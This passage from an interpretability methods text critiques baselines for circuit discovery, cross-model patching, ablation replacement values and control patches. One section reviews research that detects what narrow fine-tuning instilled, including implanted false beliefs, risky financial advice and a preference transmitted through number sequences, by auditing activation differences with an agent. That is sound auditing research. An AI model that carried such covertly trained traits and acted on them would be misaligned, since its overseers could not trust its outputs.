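In the entity-tracking study, the random circuits failed almost completely, and Xu made too few draws for a useful p-value. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, report a case with neither problem. Their model is a small transformer that classifies jets, sprays of particles from a collision, by whether they came from a top quark. The part they studied has 16 attention heads, four in each of four layers.

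They switched off each head in turn and kept the six whose removal hurt the model most. The score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random top-quark jet above a random other jet, so guessing gives 0.5. The full model scores 0.979, and it scores 0.953 with the other ten heads switched off.

Rai and Ganguly then tested 200 random sets of six heads. The mean AUC was 0.869, with a standard deviation of 0.125, and 8 of the 200 scored 0.953 or higher. So

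p = (1 + 8) / (1 + 200) = 9/201 ≈ 0.045

The chosen heads perform better than most sets of six, but if the rate of 8 in 200 is typical, about 320 of the 8,008 possible sets match or beat them. The circuit keeps 95 per cent of above-chance performance, while the average random set keeps 77 per cent. Rai and Ganguly say that the circuit is not uniquely good and that the model seems somewhat redundant.

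The count is the better measure here because the random sets' AUCs are not normally distributed. AUC has a ceiling, and a minority of very poor sets lowers the mean and widens the spread. The circuit is therefore only 0.67 standard deviations above the random mean, and a test that assumed a normal distribution would give a p-value of about 0.25. Rai and Ganguly declined to report such a test for a similar reason.

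A p-value of 0.045 is also imprecise. If 8 of 200 random sets do as well as the circuit, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8 per cent. Testing all 8,008 sets would remove this uncertainty by giving the circuit's exact rank, and would take about 40 times the work of the first 200.

A baseline that matches the circuit's layers would be stronger and might well change the result. Rai and Ganguly drew their random sets from all 16 heads without matching layers. The circuit has two heads from the first layer, three from the second, none from the third and one from the fourth. Three of the four heads in the third layer showed no significant benefit when tested alone, so random sets that include them start at a disadvantage. Only 96 sets have the same number of heads in each layer as the circuit, and testing them all would take less work than testing the original 200 draws.

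One head also dominates the circuit. On its own it reaches 88.6 per cent of the full model's AUC, or about 0.87, which is the average for six random heads. About 75 of the 200 random sets should include this head by chance. If all eight sets that matched the circuit were among these, then roughly one in nine sets with that head did as well as the circuit, and the evidence for the other five heads would be slight. Listing the heads in each successful set would show whether this is the case.

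Rai and Ganguly argue that another merit of the circuit is its clear structure, in which one head supplies the signal, others relay it and a last one reads it out. They add that random sets do not generally have such a structure, but they patched only the six chosen heads and so did not test this claim.

### Circuits that all pass and still differ

Chen and colleagues found two IOI circuits, which shows that a circuit can do a task without being the only one that can. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows the same for circuits that outperformed every random set they were compared with. In the paper's word-copying task, the model sees five unrelated words followed by a sixth, then ten other words, then the first five again, and must produce the sixth. The researchers used five Pythia language models and five samples of words, four from different frequency bands and one mixed. They ran an automatic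 search three times for each combination of model and sample, which gave 75 circuits.

The researchers compared each circuit with 100 random sets of equally many connections, and every circuit beat all 100, which gives p = 1/101, or about 0.01, for each circuit. This baseline is fairly weak because they picked connections individually and did not require them to form a route through the model. In the largest model, the circuits contain under 3 per cent of the connections, so many random sets of that size may carry no signal from input to output.

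Running circuits more loosely would have caused the opposite problem. Many studies keep every connection that leaves a chosen component, even those the search rejected. For the connections common to all five kinds of input, this raised accuracy from 0.12–0.62 to 0.51–0.99. Random connections are scattered over most of the model's components, so a random set tested this way would keep much of the model. The random sets have to match the circuit in what the test leaves running, which may be far more than the chosen connections.

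All 75 circuits passed, but searches on the same kind of input found quite different circuits. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three searches on the same frequency band. The circuits still worked about equally well on prompts made for another search, where their average accuracy across the five models was between 99.0 and 101.7 per cent of their accuracy on their own prompts.

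In a second example, some connections that appeared only in circuits for one frequency band, such as rare words, helped with copying in general. Adding them to the common core raised accuracy on that band by between 0.12 and 0.76, depending on the model, while adding equally many random connections raised it by at most 0.03. Their absence from the other bands' circuits suggests a special mechanism, and the comparison with random connections would have supported it. But the same connections improved accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97 per cent as much.

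Different search methods can also produce different circuits for the same task. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports results for six methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. One method's circuit had a perfect faithfulness score of 1.000, although none of its top-ranked heads belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. The method whose top heads overlapped most with that circuit scored only 0.217 for faithfulness.

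Repeating the search is the obvious remedy, and it can show that part of the claim holds. In the four larger Pythia models, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five kinds of input recovered at least 99 per cent of the accuracy gap between the common core and the full circuits. Connections found for only one kind of input were mostly accidents of a single search, with about nine in ten appearing in just one of the three searches. A researcher who had searched once would have had a circuit that beat every random set, but could not have known which of its connections another search would have replaced.

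## Locating what fine-tuning changed: patching against activation differences

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the base model, usually on a narrower set of data. The base and fine-tuned models have the same architecture but behave differently, so we can ask which components account for the difference. In cross-model activation patching, we run both models on the same input and insert chosen activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model. Because the input is the same, any effect of the patch must come from what fine-tuning changed.

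The usual measure is recovery, the share of the gap between the two models that the patch closes. It is the normalised effect again, with the base model in place of the corrupted run and the fine-tuned model in place of the clean one:

recovery = (patched − base) / (fine-tuned − base)

Recovery is negative when a patch makes the base model worse, and above 1 when the patched model outscores the fine-tuned one. The formula is useless when fine-tuning hardly changed the score, because dividing by a tiny gap turns noise into large recoveries.

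### The first use, on entity tracking

Prakash and colleagues introduced the method to explain why the two arithmetic models, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, track entities better than Llama-7B. They first worked out what the circuit's four groups of heads do. Structure Readers collect information about each box, Position Detectors detect the correct object's position in the text, Position Transmitters pass that position on, and Value Fetchers use it to find the object and copy it to the output. They then patched the fine-tuned heads' outputs into Llama-7B, one group at a time.

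Patching the Value Fetchers alone raised Llama-7B to the accuracy of the fine-tuned models. Patching the Position Transmitters also raised its accuracy substantially. Either patch could have failed, since fine-tuning could have changed how the heads encode information so much that Llama-7B could no longer use it.

The four groups serve as baselines for one another, but the main text reports no patch of random heads, or of the heads whose activations changed most. The study's ten random circuits belong to its separate test of the circuit. Random heads would be a far better baseline for cross-model patching than they were for that test, because a patch that transfers nothing useful should leave accuracy near Llama-7B's usual 0.66.

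Even a comparison with random heads would not rule out the possibility that the improvement arises earlier in the network. As with the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example, the Value Fetchers' activations already reflect any earlier improvement, so patching them could restore the behaviour even if fine-tuning had left their own weights untouched. Prakash and colleagues suspect that other components contribute to the improvement. Their result supports the claim that the improvement passes through these heads, but not that fine-tuning improved them.

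### Patching weights instead of activations

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, proposed a test that can distinguish components that fine-tuning changed from those that only relay a change made upstream. They copy a component's weights, instead of its activations, from the fine-tuned model into the base model. If a head only relays a change, its weights are the same in both models, so copying them does nothing, although patching its activation might recover the whole gap between the models.

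They applied this to instruction following, where the output is open-ended text and no single token shows whether the model has understood the instruction, so they measured an internal state instead. They averaged the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations with and without the instruction, and scored each model by how closely its activation at that point aligned with this direction. Recovery is the share of the alignment gap that the copied weights close. Testing every neuron this way would take too long, so they estimated each neuron's effect by multiplying each weight's change by the score's sensitivity to that weight. They concluded that early components are the likely source of the change, that middle-layer heads gather and route it, and that later components turn it into text.

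A weight patch needs the same matched random baseline as an activation patch. It should also beat a ranking of components by how much their weights changed, which requires no model runs. Copying one component at a time can miss components that matter, because a changed component may have its new effect only when its inputs have changed too.

### The activation-difference baseline

The activation-difference baseline is the corresponding ranking for activations. We run both models on the same prompts and rank components by how much their activations differ between the models, largest first. This takes only two runs per prompt and no patching.

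Its weakness is that a component can change a lot and affect the output very little. For small changes,

effect on the score ≈ sensitivity of the score × change in the activation

Suppose one head's activation moves by 10 units and each unit raises the score by 0.01, while another head's moves by 1 unit that raises the score by 0.5. The second head has the larger effect, 0.5 against 0.1, but a ranking by size of change puts the first head on top. Size also ignores direction, and a large change can lower the score. Sizes are hard to compare across layers too. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, point out that activations tend to grow with depth, so a ranking by size would favour late layers whatever the task.

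Patching components one at a time avoids these problems but can count the same effect twice. Suppose fine-tuning changed component A, which affects the output only through component B. Patching either one recovers the whole gap, so their separate scores add up to twice the effect of patching both. We can use the separate scores to rank candidates, but we have to measure the chosen set's recovery by patching its components together.

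### Planted heads and distractors

In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee compared these rankings on a small transformer where the right answer was known. The model has four layers with four attention heads each and sorts sequences of 32 tokens into four classes. It first learned to read the class from tokens at three fixed positions. Asiaee then moved the informative tokens to three other positions and retrained only three heads, so those heads carry the whole change.

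To mislead the activation-difference baseline, Asiaee replaced three other heads with copies of the three retrained heads and multiplied the copies' output weights by 0.05. The activations of these distractors still change strongly, but the scaling reduces what they add to the residual stream to a twentieth.

Each method picked three heads. The table gives the overlap between these and the planted heads, averaged over five training runs. Overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, so a method that picks two of the three planted heads scores 2/4, or 0.5.

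| Method | Planted heads only | Noise added to other heads | Distractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy patching | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Sensitivity × change | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Size of activation change | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Random | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Greedy patching builds the set by repeatedly adding whichever head raises recovery most. With distractors, its score of 0.80 and the reported standard error imply that it found 13 of the 15 planted heads over the five runs. By the same reasoning, patching one head at a time found 11 and the activation-difference baseline found 9.

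So the baseline can fail, for the reason we would expect. But it made no mistakes in the other two conditions, where every form of patching made some. On language models, Asiaee used one-at-a-time patching, which beat the baseline here by only two heads in fifteen.

The distractors' effect on the baseline also depends on Asiaee measuring each head's activation before its output weights. Measuring what each head adds to the residual stream would shrink the distractors' changes twentyfold and would probably restore the ranking, with almost no extra computation. A strong activation-difference baseline should therefore use that measurement.

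Asiaee repeated the test on a linear model of 20 nodes, five of them planted. Greedy patching found all five in every condition, but the overlap for the activation-difference baseline fell to 0.39 with distractors.

### Three fine-tuned language models

The main experiments use Pythia-410M, a small open language model with 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks, or 408 components. Asiaee fine-tuned all its weights separately on three datasets: GSM8K (school maths problems with worked solutions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and PubMedQA (biomedical questions with the answer yes, no or maybe). There were three fine-tuned models per dataset, each trained on 1,024 examples with a different random seed.

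The score is the average log-probability that the model gives each token of the reference answer, including the end-of-text token. The rankings come from one set of 500 questions and were tested on a separate 500. Patching all 408 components recovered between 99.7 and 101.3 per cent of the gain, so together these components carry the whole difference.

To compare the rankings, Asiaee plotted recovery against the share of components patched and took the area under the curve up to 30 per cent of components. A ranking that reached full recovery immediately would score about 0.3.

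| Ranking | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching one component at a time | +0.250 | +0.293 | +0.299 |
| Random | +0.131 | +0.193 | +0.218 |
| Size of activation change | −0.118 | +0.225 | +0.287 |

Patching ranked first in all nine models. On GSM8K the activation-difference baseline did much worse than random, because patching the most-changed components first lowered the base model's score below its unpatched level. The MLP blocks are a likely cause, if they changed most and were therefore patched before the heads. Patching all 24 MLP blocks without any heads lowered the score by 1.6 times the gain from fine-tuning, while patching all 384 heads without the MLP blocks recovered 74 per cent of the gain.

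On PubMedQA, the activation-difference baseline almost matched patching. Asiaee then repeated that task once on Pythia-1.4B, which has the same number of components. The top five components by patching recovered 94 per cent of the gain, five random ones recovered 4 per cent, and the five with the largest activation changes recovered −71 per cent. The two results are not fully comparable, because the first is an area under the curve covering up to 122 components and the second uses only five. Still, a good score for the baseline on one model is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

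The random baseline is weaker than it looks. In the larger model, the top five components by patching are all MLP blocks, but only 24 of the 408 components are MLP blocks, so about three in four random sets of five contain none. A matched baseline would use five random MLP blocks. The language-model tests also omit the ranking by sensitivity times change, which had outperformed one-at-a-time patching when there were distractors.

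### What the top five components carry

A high recovery shows that a set carries the gain in the score, but not what the gain consists of. Here, most of the gain is something other than knowledge of the subject.

| | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 0.020 | 0.227 | 0.404 |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 0.035 | 0.239 | 0.541 |
| Accuracy without any knowledge | | 0.25 | 0.540 |
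| Share of the gain from the end-of-text token | 6% | 89% | 62% |
| Gain recovered by the top five components | 34% | 93% | 103% |

On GSM8K, accuracy rises by seven or eight questions out of 500. On MMLU, the fine-tuned model does no better than guessing. On PubMedQA, it answers "yes" to 99.7 per cent of questions, which is right 54 per cent of the time. Asiaee therefore measured probabilities instead of accuracy, and states that the results concern changes in the likelihood of the answer text, including its format and where it stops.

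In the two domains where five components are enough, most of the gain comes from learning to stop after the answer. These fine-tuned models predict the answer itself no better than guessing from how often each answer occurs. The MMLU result is therefore good evidence that a few components carry the habit of giving one letter and stopping, but not that they carry knowledge of 57 subjects. On GSM8K, where stopping accounts for little of the gain, 16 components recovered only 69 per cent. Part of the gain there is still format, since 97 per cent of the fine-tuned model's solutions contain the dataset's marker for a final answer and none of the base model's do.

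The choice of score also affects which components rank highest. Asiaee's ranking of components by their effect on MMLU accuracy had no relation to the ranking by likelihood. The MMLU rankings were also unstable between models fine-tuned with different seeds, with an average overlap of 0.21 among the top eight components, compared with 0.78 in the other two domains.

### Training only the chosen parts

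If a few components carry what fine-tuning added, training only those next time seems natural. Asiaee tested this with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to some of them. The experiment compared four ways of choosing 6, 12 or 18 of the model's 24 layers to train, plus a fifth option that spread the same number of trainable values over all 24. The table gives the average test loss, where lower is better.

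| Layers trained | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by patching | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.178 |
| Random | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.192 |
| Largest weight change in full fine-tuning | 1.278 | 0.739 | 1.226 |
| Largest activation gap between domains | 1.299 | 0.733 | 1.222 |
| All layers | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.296 |

On GSM8K, the layers chosen by patching did worst of all, trailing random layers by about 3 per cent of what full fine-tuning gained. On the other two tasks they did slightly better than random layers, but by less than the variation between seeds. Asiaee also tried training only one to three layers on MMLU and PubMedQA, a setting where the choice should matter more, and found no clear difference from random layers.

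Asiaee could have made better use of the patching results, having chosen the layers by the scores of their heads alone although MLP blocks were among the highest-ranked components. Even with a better choice of layers, good patching results need not lead to good training results. Asiaee proves that the trained model's shortfall is at most a constant times the sum of two distances, one from the patched model to the fine-tuned model and one from the trained model to the patched model. A good choice of components makes the first distance small, but the second depends on whether a small change to nearby weights can reproduce the activations that the patch copied in.

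### Where plain differences did better

The activation-difference baseline did well in other experiments, and in one it beat a carefully worked-out hypothesis. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Earlier work had found that the model represents the numbers involved as positions on circles, known as Fourier features. On a circle with period 10, for example, 3 and 13 occupy the same point.

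The base model answered 36.3 per cent of 1,074 such questions correctly. Todd and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on correct answers, which raised accuracy to 71.9 per cent. They trained another copy only to arrange its activations for the starting month and the offset into sharper circles, without scoring its answers, and it reached 73.3 per cent. The circles became sharper in both copies, so this was a plausible explanation for the improvement.

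They tested this by patching only the part of the activation that lies in the planes of those circles, at the last token in layer 18. Accuracy went from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent, and a random subspace of the same size did no worse. They then took the 16 directions along which the activations of the two models differed most. Patching these raised accuracy to 65.5 per cent for the copy trained on answers and 68.9 per cent for the copy trained on circles, while 16 random directions gave 36.5 per cent. By the recovery formula, that is 82 and 88 per cent of the gain. (Todd and colleagues give 91 to 94 per cent, but they divide the two accuracies directly, which credits the patch with the 36 points that the base model already had.)

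In further patches, Todd and colleagues replaced each prompt's values along the 16 directions with the average for all prompts with the same sum of month and offset. Accuracy was still above 60 per cent. So fine-tuning seems to have improved the model's representation of the sum, and this improvement lies mostly outside the planes for the month and the offset. Sharper circles for the month and the offset may help to produce it, but patching them in at layer 18 is not enough.

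Although the same planes patched badly, they were a good target for training. When Todd and colleagues trained the model to form circles in random planes instead, accuracy fell to 28.4 per cent. Patching and training results also differed in Asiaee's GSM8K test, where components that patched well were a poor guide to where to train.

This experiment was an easier test of plain differences than Asiaee's. Both fine-tuned copies differ from the base model in a single early layer, so the layers after 18 are identical and almost everything that affects the answer passes through the patched activation. Patching 64 directions recovered nearly the whole gain. Todd and colleagues therefore only had to find 16 directions within an activation already known to carry the effect, whereas Asiaee had to compare heads and MLP blocks across the network. Todd and colleagues also computed the directions from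 the same prompts they tested them on, which may inflate the result slightly.

A second task gave a similar result. The model had to start new lines at a consistent width, and a helix in its activations tracks the number of characters since the last line break. Fine-tuning cut the average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6 or 7.3, depending on the method, but patching the fine-tuned helix into the base model reduced it only to 12.9.

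Feng and colleagues compared selection methods for steering and found much smaller differences between them. Their method rescales up to 100 single dimensions of a model's activations, chosen by how consistently each is higher, or lower, for the good answer in pairs of good and bad answers. These are differences between examples within one model, so the experiment bears on ranking by difference in general, not on fine-tuning.

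Steering Gemma2-9B-it on dimensions ranked by counting the signs of activation differences raised its average accuracy over five reasoning and maths tasks from 78.21 to 83.96 per cent. Ranking dimensions by the size of the difference achieved 85 per cent of that improvement, reaching 83.12 per cent, while choosing them at random gave 79.08 per cent. If the paper had compared its ranking only with random dimensions, counting signs would seem responsible for nearly five points. Its advantage over ranking by size is only 0.84 points, and Feng and colleagues give no error bars for this comparison. The two rankings are also closely related, since one counts the signs of the differences and the other uses their size.

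Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, used activation differences to choose which weights to copy from one model to another. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version specialised in maths, which had become worse at science questions in nine languages. They found the output dimensions that differed most between the two models on science text and copied the corresponding weights, 4.7 per cent of the total, into the maths model. Its average science score rose from 12.3 to 16.0 per cent, while three established merging methods scored between 13.0 and 13.4. The general model scored 25.5, so copying the weights recovered 28 per cent of the gap.

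Those scores are hard to interpret because the science test, GPQA, has four options per question and even the general model scored close to chance. The maths model scored far below chance, which suggests that it often failed to give an answer in the expected form. As with MMLU in Asiaee's experiment, some of what the method transferred may be the answer format. The merging methods also differ from this one in more than the choice of weights, so using the same number of random dimensions would have been a cleaner baseline for the claim about location.

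Jin and colleagues compared the 1 per cent of dimensions whose activations differed most with the 1 per cent whose weights differed most. Only 3.8 to 5.6 per cent of the first group were also in the second, compared with the 1 per cent expected by chance. A dimension's activations can change because its inputs changed, even if its weights did not, so the activation-difference baseline is a poor guide to where training altered the model.

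### What differences reveal about narrow fine-tuning

Activation differences can show what a model learned in fine-tuning much better than where in the model it learned it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models, each fine-tuned for a single peculiarity, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, then averaged the activation differences in a middle layer across texts, separately for each of the first five tokens.

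They then translated these averages into words by inserting them into a prompt that makes the model name a related token. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, and its average difference produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding the differences to a model's activations also made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data.

The baseline for this claim uses only the models' ordinary responses. Minder and colleagues gave an AI agent the translated words and steered texts, let it put five prompts to both models, and asked it what the fine-tuning had been for. It identified the general purpose in 91 per cent of cases. A second agent, which saw only ordinary responses but could put 50 prompts to the models, succeeded in 39 per cent. This is a strong baseline because the second agent had ten times as many prompts. Prompting alone worked very well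 only for a group of models trained to play a word-guessing game, because their responses openly revealed the game.

To check whether the difference affects behaviour, the researchers reset the fine-tuned models' activations along this one direction to the base model's values. In all three models, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse. On ordinary text, predictions improved in two of the models, which suggests that the direction is a form of overfitting. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, the effect on ordinary text was about the same as for the baseline.

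The baseline Minder and colleagues chose for this test is worth copying. They took the difference between the base model's activations at two random positions in chat text, and repeated this 64 times. The model plausibly uses such directions. A purely random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions may have almost no effect on later layers, so nearly any real direction would have a larger effect. The activation differences had more effect than purely random directions, and the fine-tuning direction still had a clearly larger effect than those differences on the fine-tuning data.

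The strength of these traces depends on how narrow the training was. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened them considerably, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general purpose of the fine-tuning. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. Many studies of fine-tuning use narrowly trained models because they are easy to make. In such a model, a small set of components that appears to carry the change may add little more than a constant push towards one topic or format. Repeating the search on a model trained with unrelated data mixed in would show whether the same components still carry the behaviour.

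## Choosing replacement values and control patches

In cross-model patching, the second model supplies the values to insert. When an experiment uses only one model, the researcher has to choose a replacement value, and that choice alone can make a component look vital or irrelevant. There are five common options.

| Replacement value | What goes in | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 for every entry | Later layers may never have received such a value in training |
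| Mean | The average over a set of prompts | It may match no real prompt |
| Gaussian noise | The original value plus random numbers | Some information survives, and later activations may leave their normal range |
| Resampled | The activation from another prompt | It carries information about that other prompt |
| Optimised | The constant that does the least damage on the task | It may encode the most common answer |

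Suppose a head's output along one direction is 10 on half of the prompts and 12 on the other half. On a prompt where it is 12, replacing it with zero changes it by 12, replacing it with the mean of 11 changes it by 1, and replacing it with a value resampled from another prompt changes it by either 2 or 0. If later layers work normally between 10 and 12 but fail at 0, zero replacement will make the head look essential even if the task barely depends on the difference between 10 and 12.

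Mean and resampled values can lead to the opposite error of missing a head that the model needs. If another head outputs 12 on every prompt, replacing its output with either value changes nothing, although the model might fail without that output.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information that the component supplied about the prompt, and only this kind of damage is evidence that the component matters. Spoofing adds false information, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or leave it with a combination of signals that never occurs in practice.

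Their remedy is to replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage on the task, which they find by gradient descent starting from the mean. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average, because it is either a constant or a random choice among constants, and a random choice does at least as much damage on average as the best constant. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resampled values must therefore be spoofing.

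For the median head or MLP block in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, replacement with an optimised constant did 33 per cent as much damage as replacement with the mean, 18 per cent as much as with resampled values and 11 per cent as much as with zero. If the damage beyond that of the optimised constant comes from the choice of replacement value, about nine tenths of the damage from zero replacement is no evidence that the component matters.

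The replacement value also changed which components ranked highest. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one from matched prompts, which differ from the originals only in the names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimised constants, about 0.83 for mean and resampled values, and 0.59 for zero.

Optimised constants could raise the score without help from any component in the circuit, especially when they replace hundreds of components at once. On a task like PubMedQA, where "yes" is right 54 per cent of the time, they could do this by pushing the model towards "yes". It is therefore worth fitting the constants on one set of prompts, testing them on another, and comparing the result with the score for always giving the most common answer.

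### Noise, token replacement and arithmetic in GPT-J

When researchers use Gaussian noise, they usually add it to the input vectors for key tokens, such as the name of a landmark, and then restore clean activations one component at a time. They can instead replace the tokens, for example by swapping "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". Zhang and Nanda changed the corruption method in this way when they retested the claim about factual recall in early-middle layers. In GPT-2 XL, the peak in those layers was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement.

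Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, two worked arithmetic problems and asked for the answer to a third. They disrupted the two numbers in the third problem, either with noise or by swapping in random numbers from the same range, and then restored one MLP layer at a time at the last token. For addition and subtraction, the disagreement went the other way, with effects up to four times more concentrated under token replacement than under noise. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. We therefore can't correct for noise by assuming that it always exaggerates how concentrated an effect is.

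They also tried the metric that Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) had used in an earlier study of arithmetic. One term usually dominates it:

(patched probability − corrupted probability) / corrupted probability

where both probabilities are for the right answer. Suppose restoring one layer raises this probability by 0.10 and restoring another raises it by 0.02. If the corrupted probability is 0.1, the two layers score 1 and 0.2. If it is 0.001, they score 100 and 20. The first layer still scores five times as high as the second, but the gap between them has grown from 0.8 to 80. In an average over prompts, a few with tiny denominators can also outweigh all the others. Token replacement usually leaves the right answer with a tiny probability, whereas noise does not, so with token replacement this metric produced an extremely sharp peak.

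Measuring probability can also hide a component if the corrupted prompt already gives the right answer a probability near zero. In the IOI task, token replacement left the right name with an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. As a result, patching detected only one of the two heads that push strongly against the right name. It detected both when the effect was measured by logit difference, which has no lower limit.

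Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing as well as removing information. On clean IOI prompts, the Name Movers gave 58 per cent of their attention to the correct name. Token replacement produced the same pattern with the two names swapped, but noise left their attention split between the names, 26 per cent to 21. Restoring the heads that normally direct the Name Movers recovered the full logit difference after token replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

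The choice of token to corrupt also mattered. The search that found only one of the three Name Movers corrupted the second mention of the repeated name. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first two names in the sentence instead, five of six combinations of metric and corruption method found all three. They recommend token replacement with the logit difference as the metric, and noise only when no suitable replacement of equal length exists.

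### When the wrong circuit scores higher

Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that a circuit's faithfulness score depends on choices such as the replacement value. This would matter less if all circuits' scores rose and fell together, because the better of two circuits would still score higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether circuits keep the same ranking in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026).

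They used four tasks with published circuits (IOI, greater-than, docstring and acronym completion) and ten small models from InterpBench, a benchmark whose models contain known circuits. They always compared two circuits of equal size, and measured two things:

- Faithfulness is how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's on 100 prompts. The values outside the circuit are zero, mean or resampled.
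- Behaviour is how often the circuit gives the full model's answer on 100 other prompts. The values outside the circuit are always resampled. (On greater-than, it is how often the circuit names a valid later year.)

Geng and colleagues call a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score has the worse behaviour.

The first experiment used variants of each known circuit rather than a search. Each variant swapped between one connection and 75 per cent of the circuit's connections for ones outside it. On greater-than, resampled values misranked 4.4 per cent of pairs and zeros misranked 53.4 per cent, which is no better than chance. In the pairs that zeros misranked, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score gave valid answers 25.5 percentage points less often than the other. Zeros are not always the worst choice, though. In comparisons between the published IOI circuit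 and its variants, zeros misranked 3.9 per cent of pairs and means misranked 33.9 per cent.

The second experiment used circuits from four automatic search methods. ACDC removes a connection if patching it barely changes the output. EAP estimates each connection's effect from a gradient, and EAP-IG averages gradients taken at several points between the two activations. Edge-SP uses training to choose which connections to keep. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs in the four language-model tasks. The figures in brackets are the average loss of behaviour in those pairs, in percentage points.

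| Search method | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 (1.82) | 23.1 (2.59) | 44.1 (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 (1.10) | 46.2 (1.54) | 37.6 (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6 (0.87) | 25.2 (1.26) | 39.9 (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 (1.96) | 18.8 (4.25) | 42.9 (11.75) |

With resampled values, a researcher who picked the more faithful of two circuits would have picked the worse one in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs. It would usually have been only slightly worse, by less than two points on average. Many of these circuits were nearly tied (the EAP-IG circuits for greater-than averaged 99.7 per cent), and a gap of one or two points on 100 prompts can easily be due to chance. Large errors were much rarer. Geng and colleagues also scored the circuits by logit difference and by probability difference. In 144 of 15,948 comparisons, or about 1 per cent, a circuit that was worse by at least five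 points scored better on all three measures.

### What the behavioural yardstick assumes

The comparison measures behaviour using resampled values, which gives resampling an advantage over zero and mean values. The rise from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent shows that zeros and resampled values often lead to different circuits. It doesn't show that the zeros are wrong unless we already accept resampling as the standard.

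Agreement on the answer is also a coarse measure. Suppose the full model gives two names probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, one circuit gives them 0.95 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The first circuit scores higher on behaviour because it gives the model's answer, but the second scores higher on faithfulness because its probabilities are far closer to the model's. If this happened on most prompts, Geng and colleagues would count the pair as misranked, although the second circuit isn't obviously the worse explanation. They acknowledge that the two measures can differ in this way, and that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

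The yardstick has some support from the ten InterpBench models, whose known circuits gave the full model's answer at least 97 per cent of the time. Behaviour also generally got worse as more of a circuit's connections were exchanged. The yardstick is much less convincing for docstring, where the published circuit gave the model's answer only 34 per cent of the time and three of the four search methods found circuits that did better on average.

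Geng and colleagues blame misranking on "context distortion". Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, and a circuit may score well because it happens to tolerate those inputs. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the search results, with a behaviour gap of at least 0.5 points and the same wrong preference on both sets of prompts. They then restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. This made the circuit with better behaviour score higher on both sets of prompts in 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that resampling had misranked. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of connections, typically the inputs to a single component, was enough.

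This is good evidence that the replacement values contributed to the wrong rankings, but the figure of 96 probably overstates their effect. The search tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair. With that many attempts, it might also overturn some correct rankings, and the main text does not report how often. The restored signals may also contain information that the circuit could not have computed.

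A researcher choosing between two circuits should score them with at least two kinds of replacement value and report how often each circuit gives the same answer as the full model. If which circuit scores higher depends on the replacement value, faithfulness is not a good enough reason to prefer either.

### Control patches: wrong place, wrong content

A control patch repeats an experiment with one change that should remove the effect if the claim is correct. The simplest control uses a random vector of the same length, as in the steering experiments.

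We can test whether a position matters by inserting the same activation at the wrong token. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) gave models a redefined week, such as one where Monday follows Wednesday, and asked which day came after a given one. They replaced the activation at the given day's name with another day's. When they did this in the middle layers of Gemma-31B, the model always answered with the day after the inserted one in the redefined order.

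When the same activation was written one token away from the day's name, the effect fell to chance by about 45 per cent of the way through the network. In the first fifth of the network, the misplaced activation still changed the answer, presumably because attention heads could read it from the neighbouring token. A successful patch in those early layers is therefore no evidence that the information has to be at the day's position.

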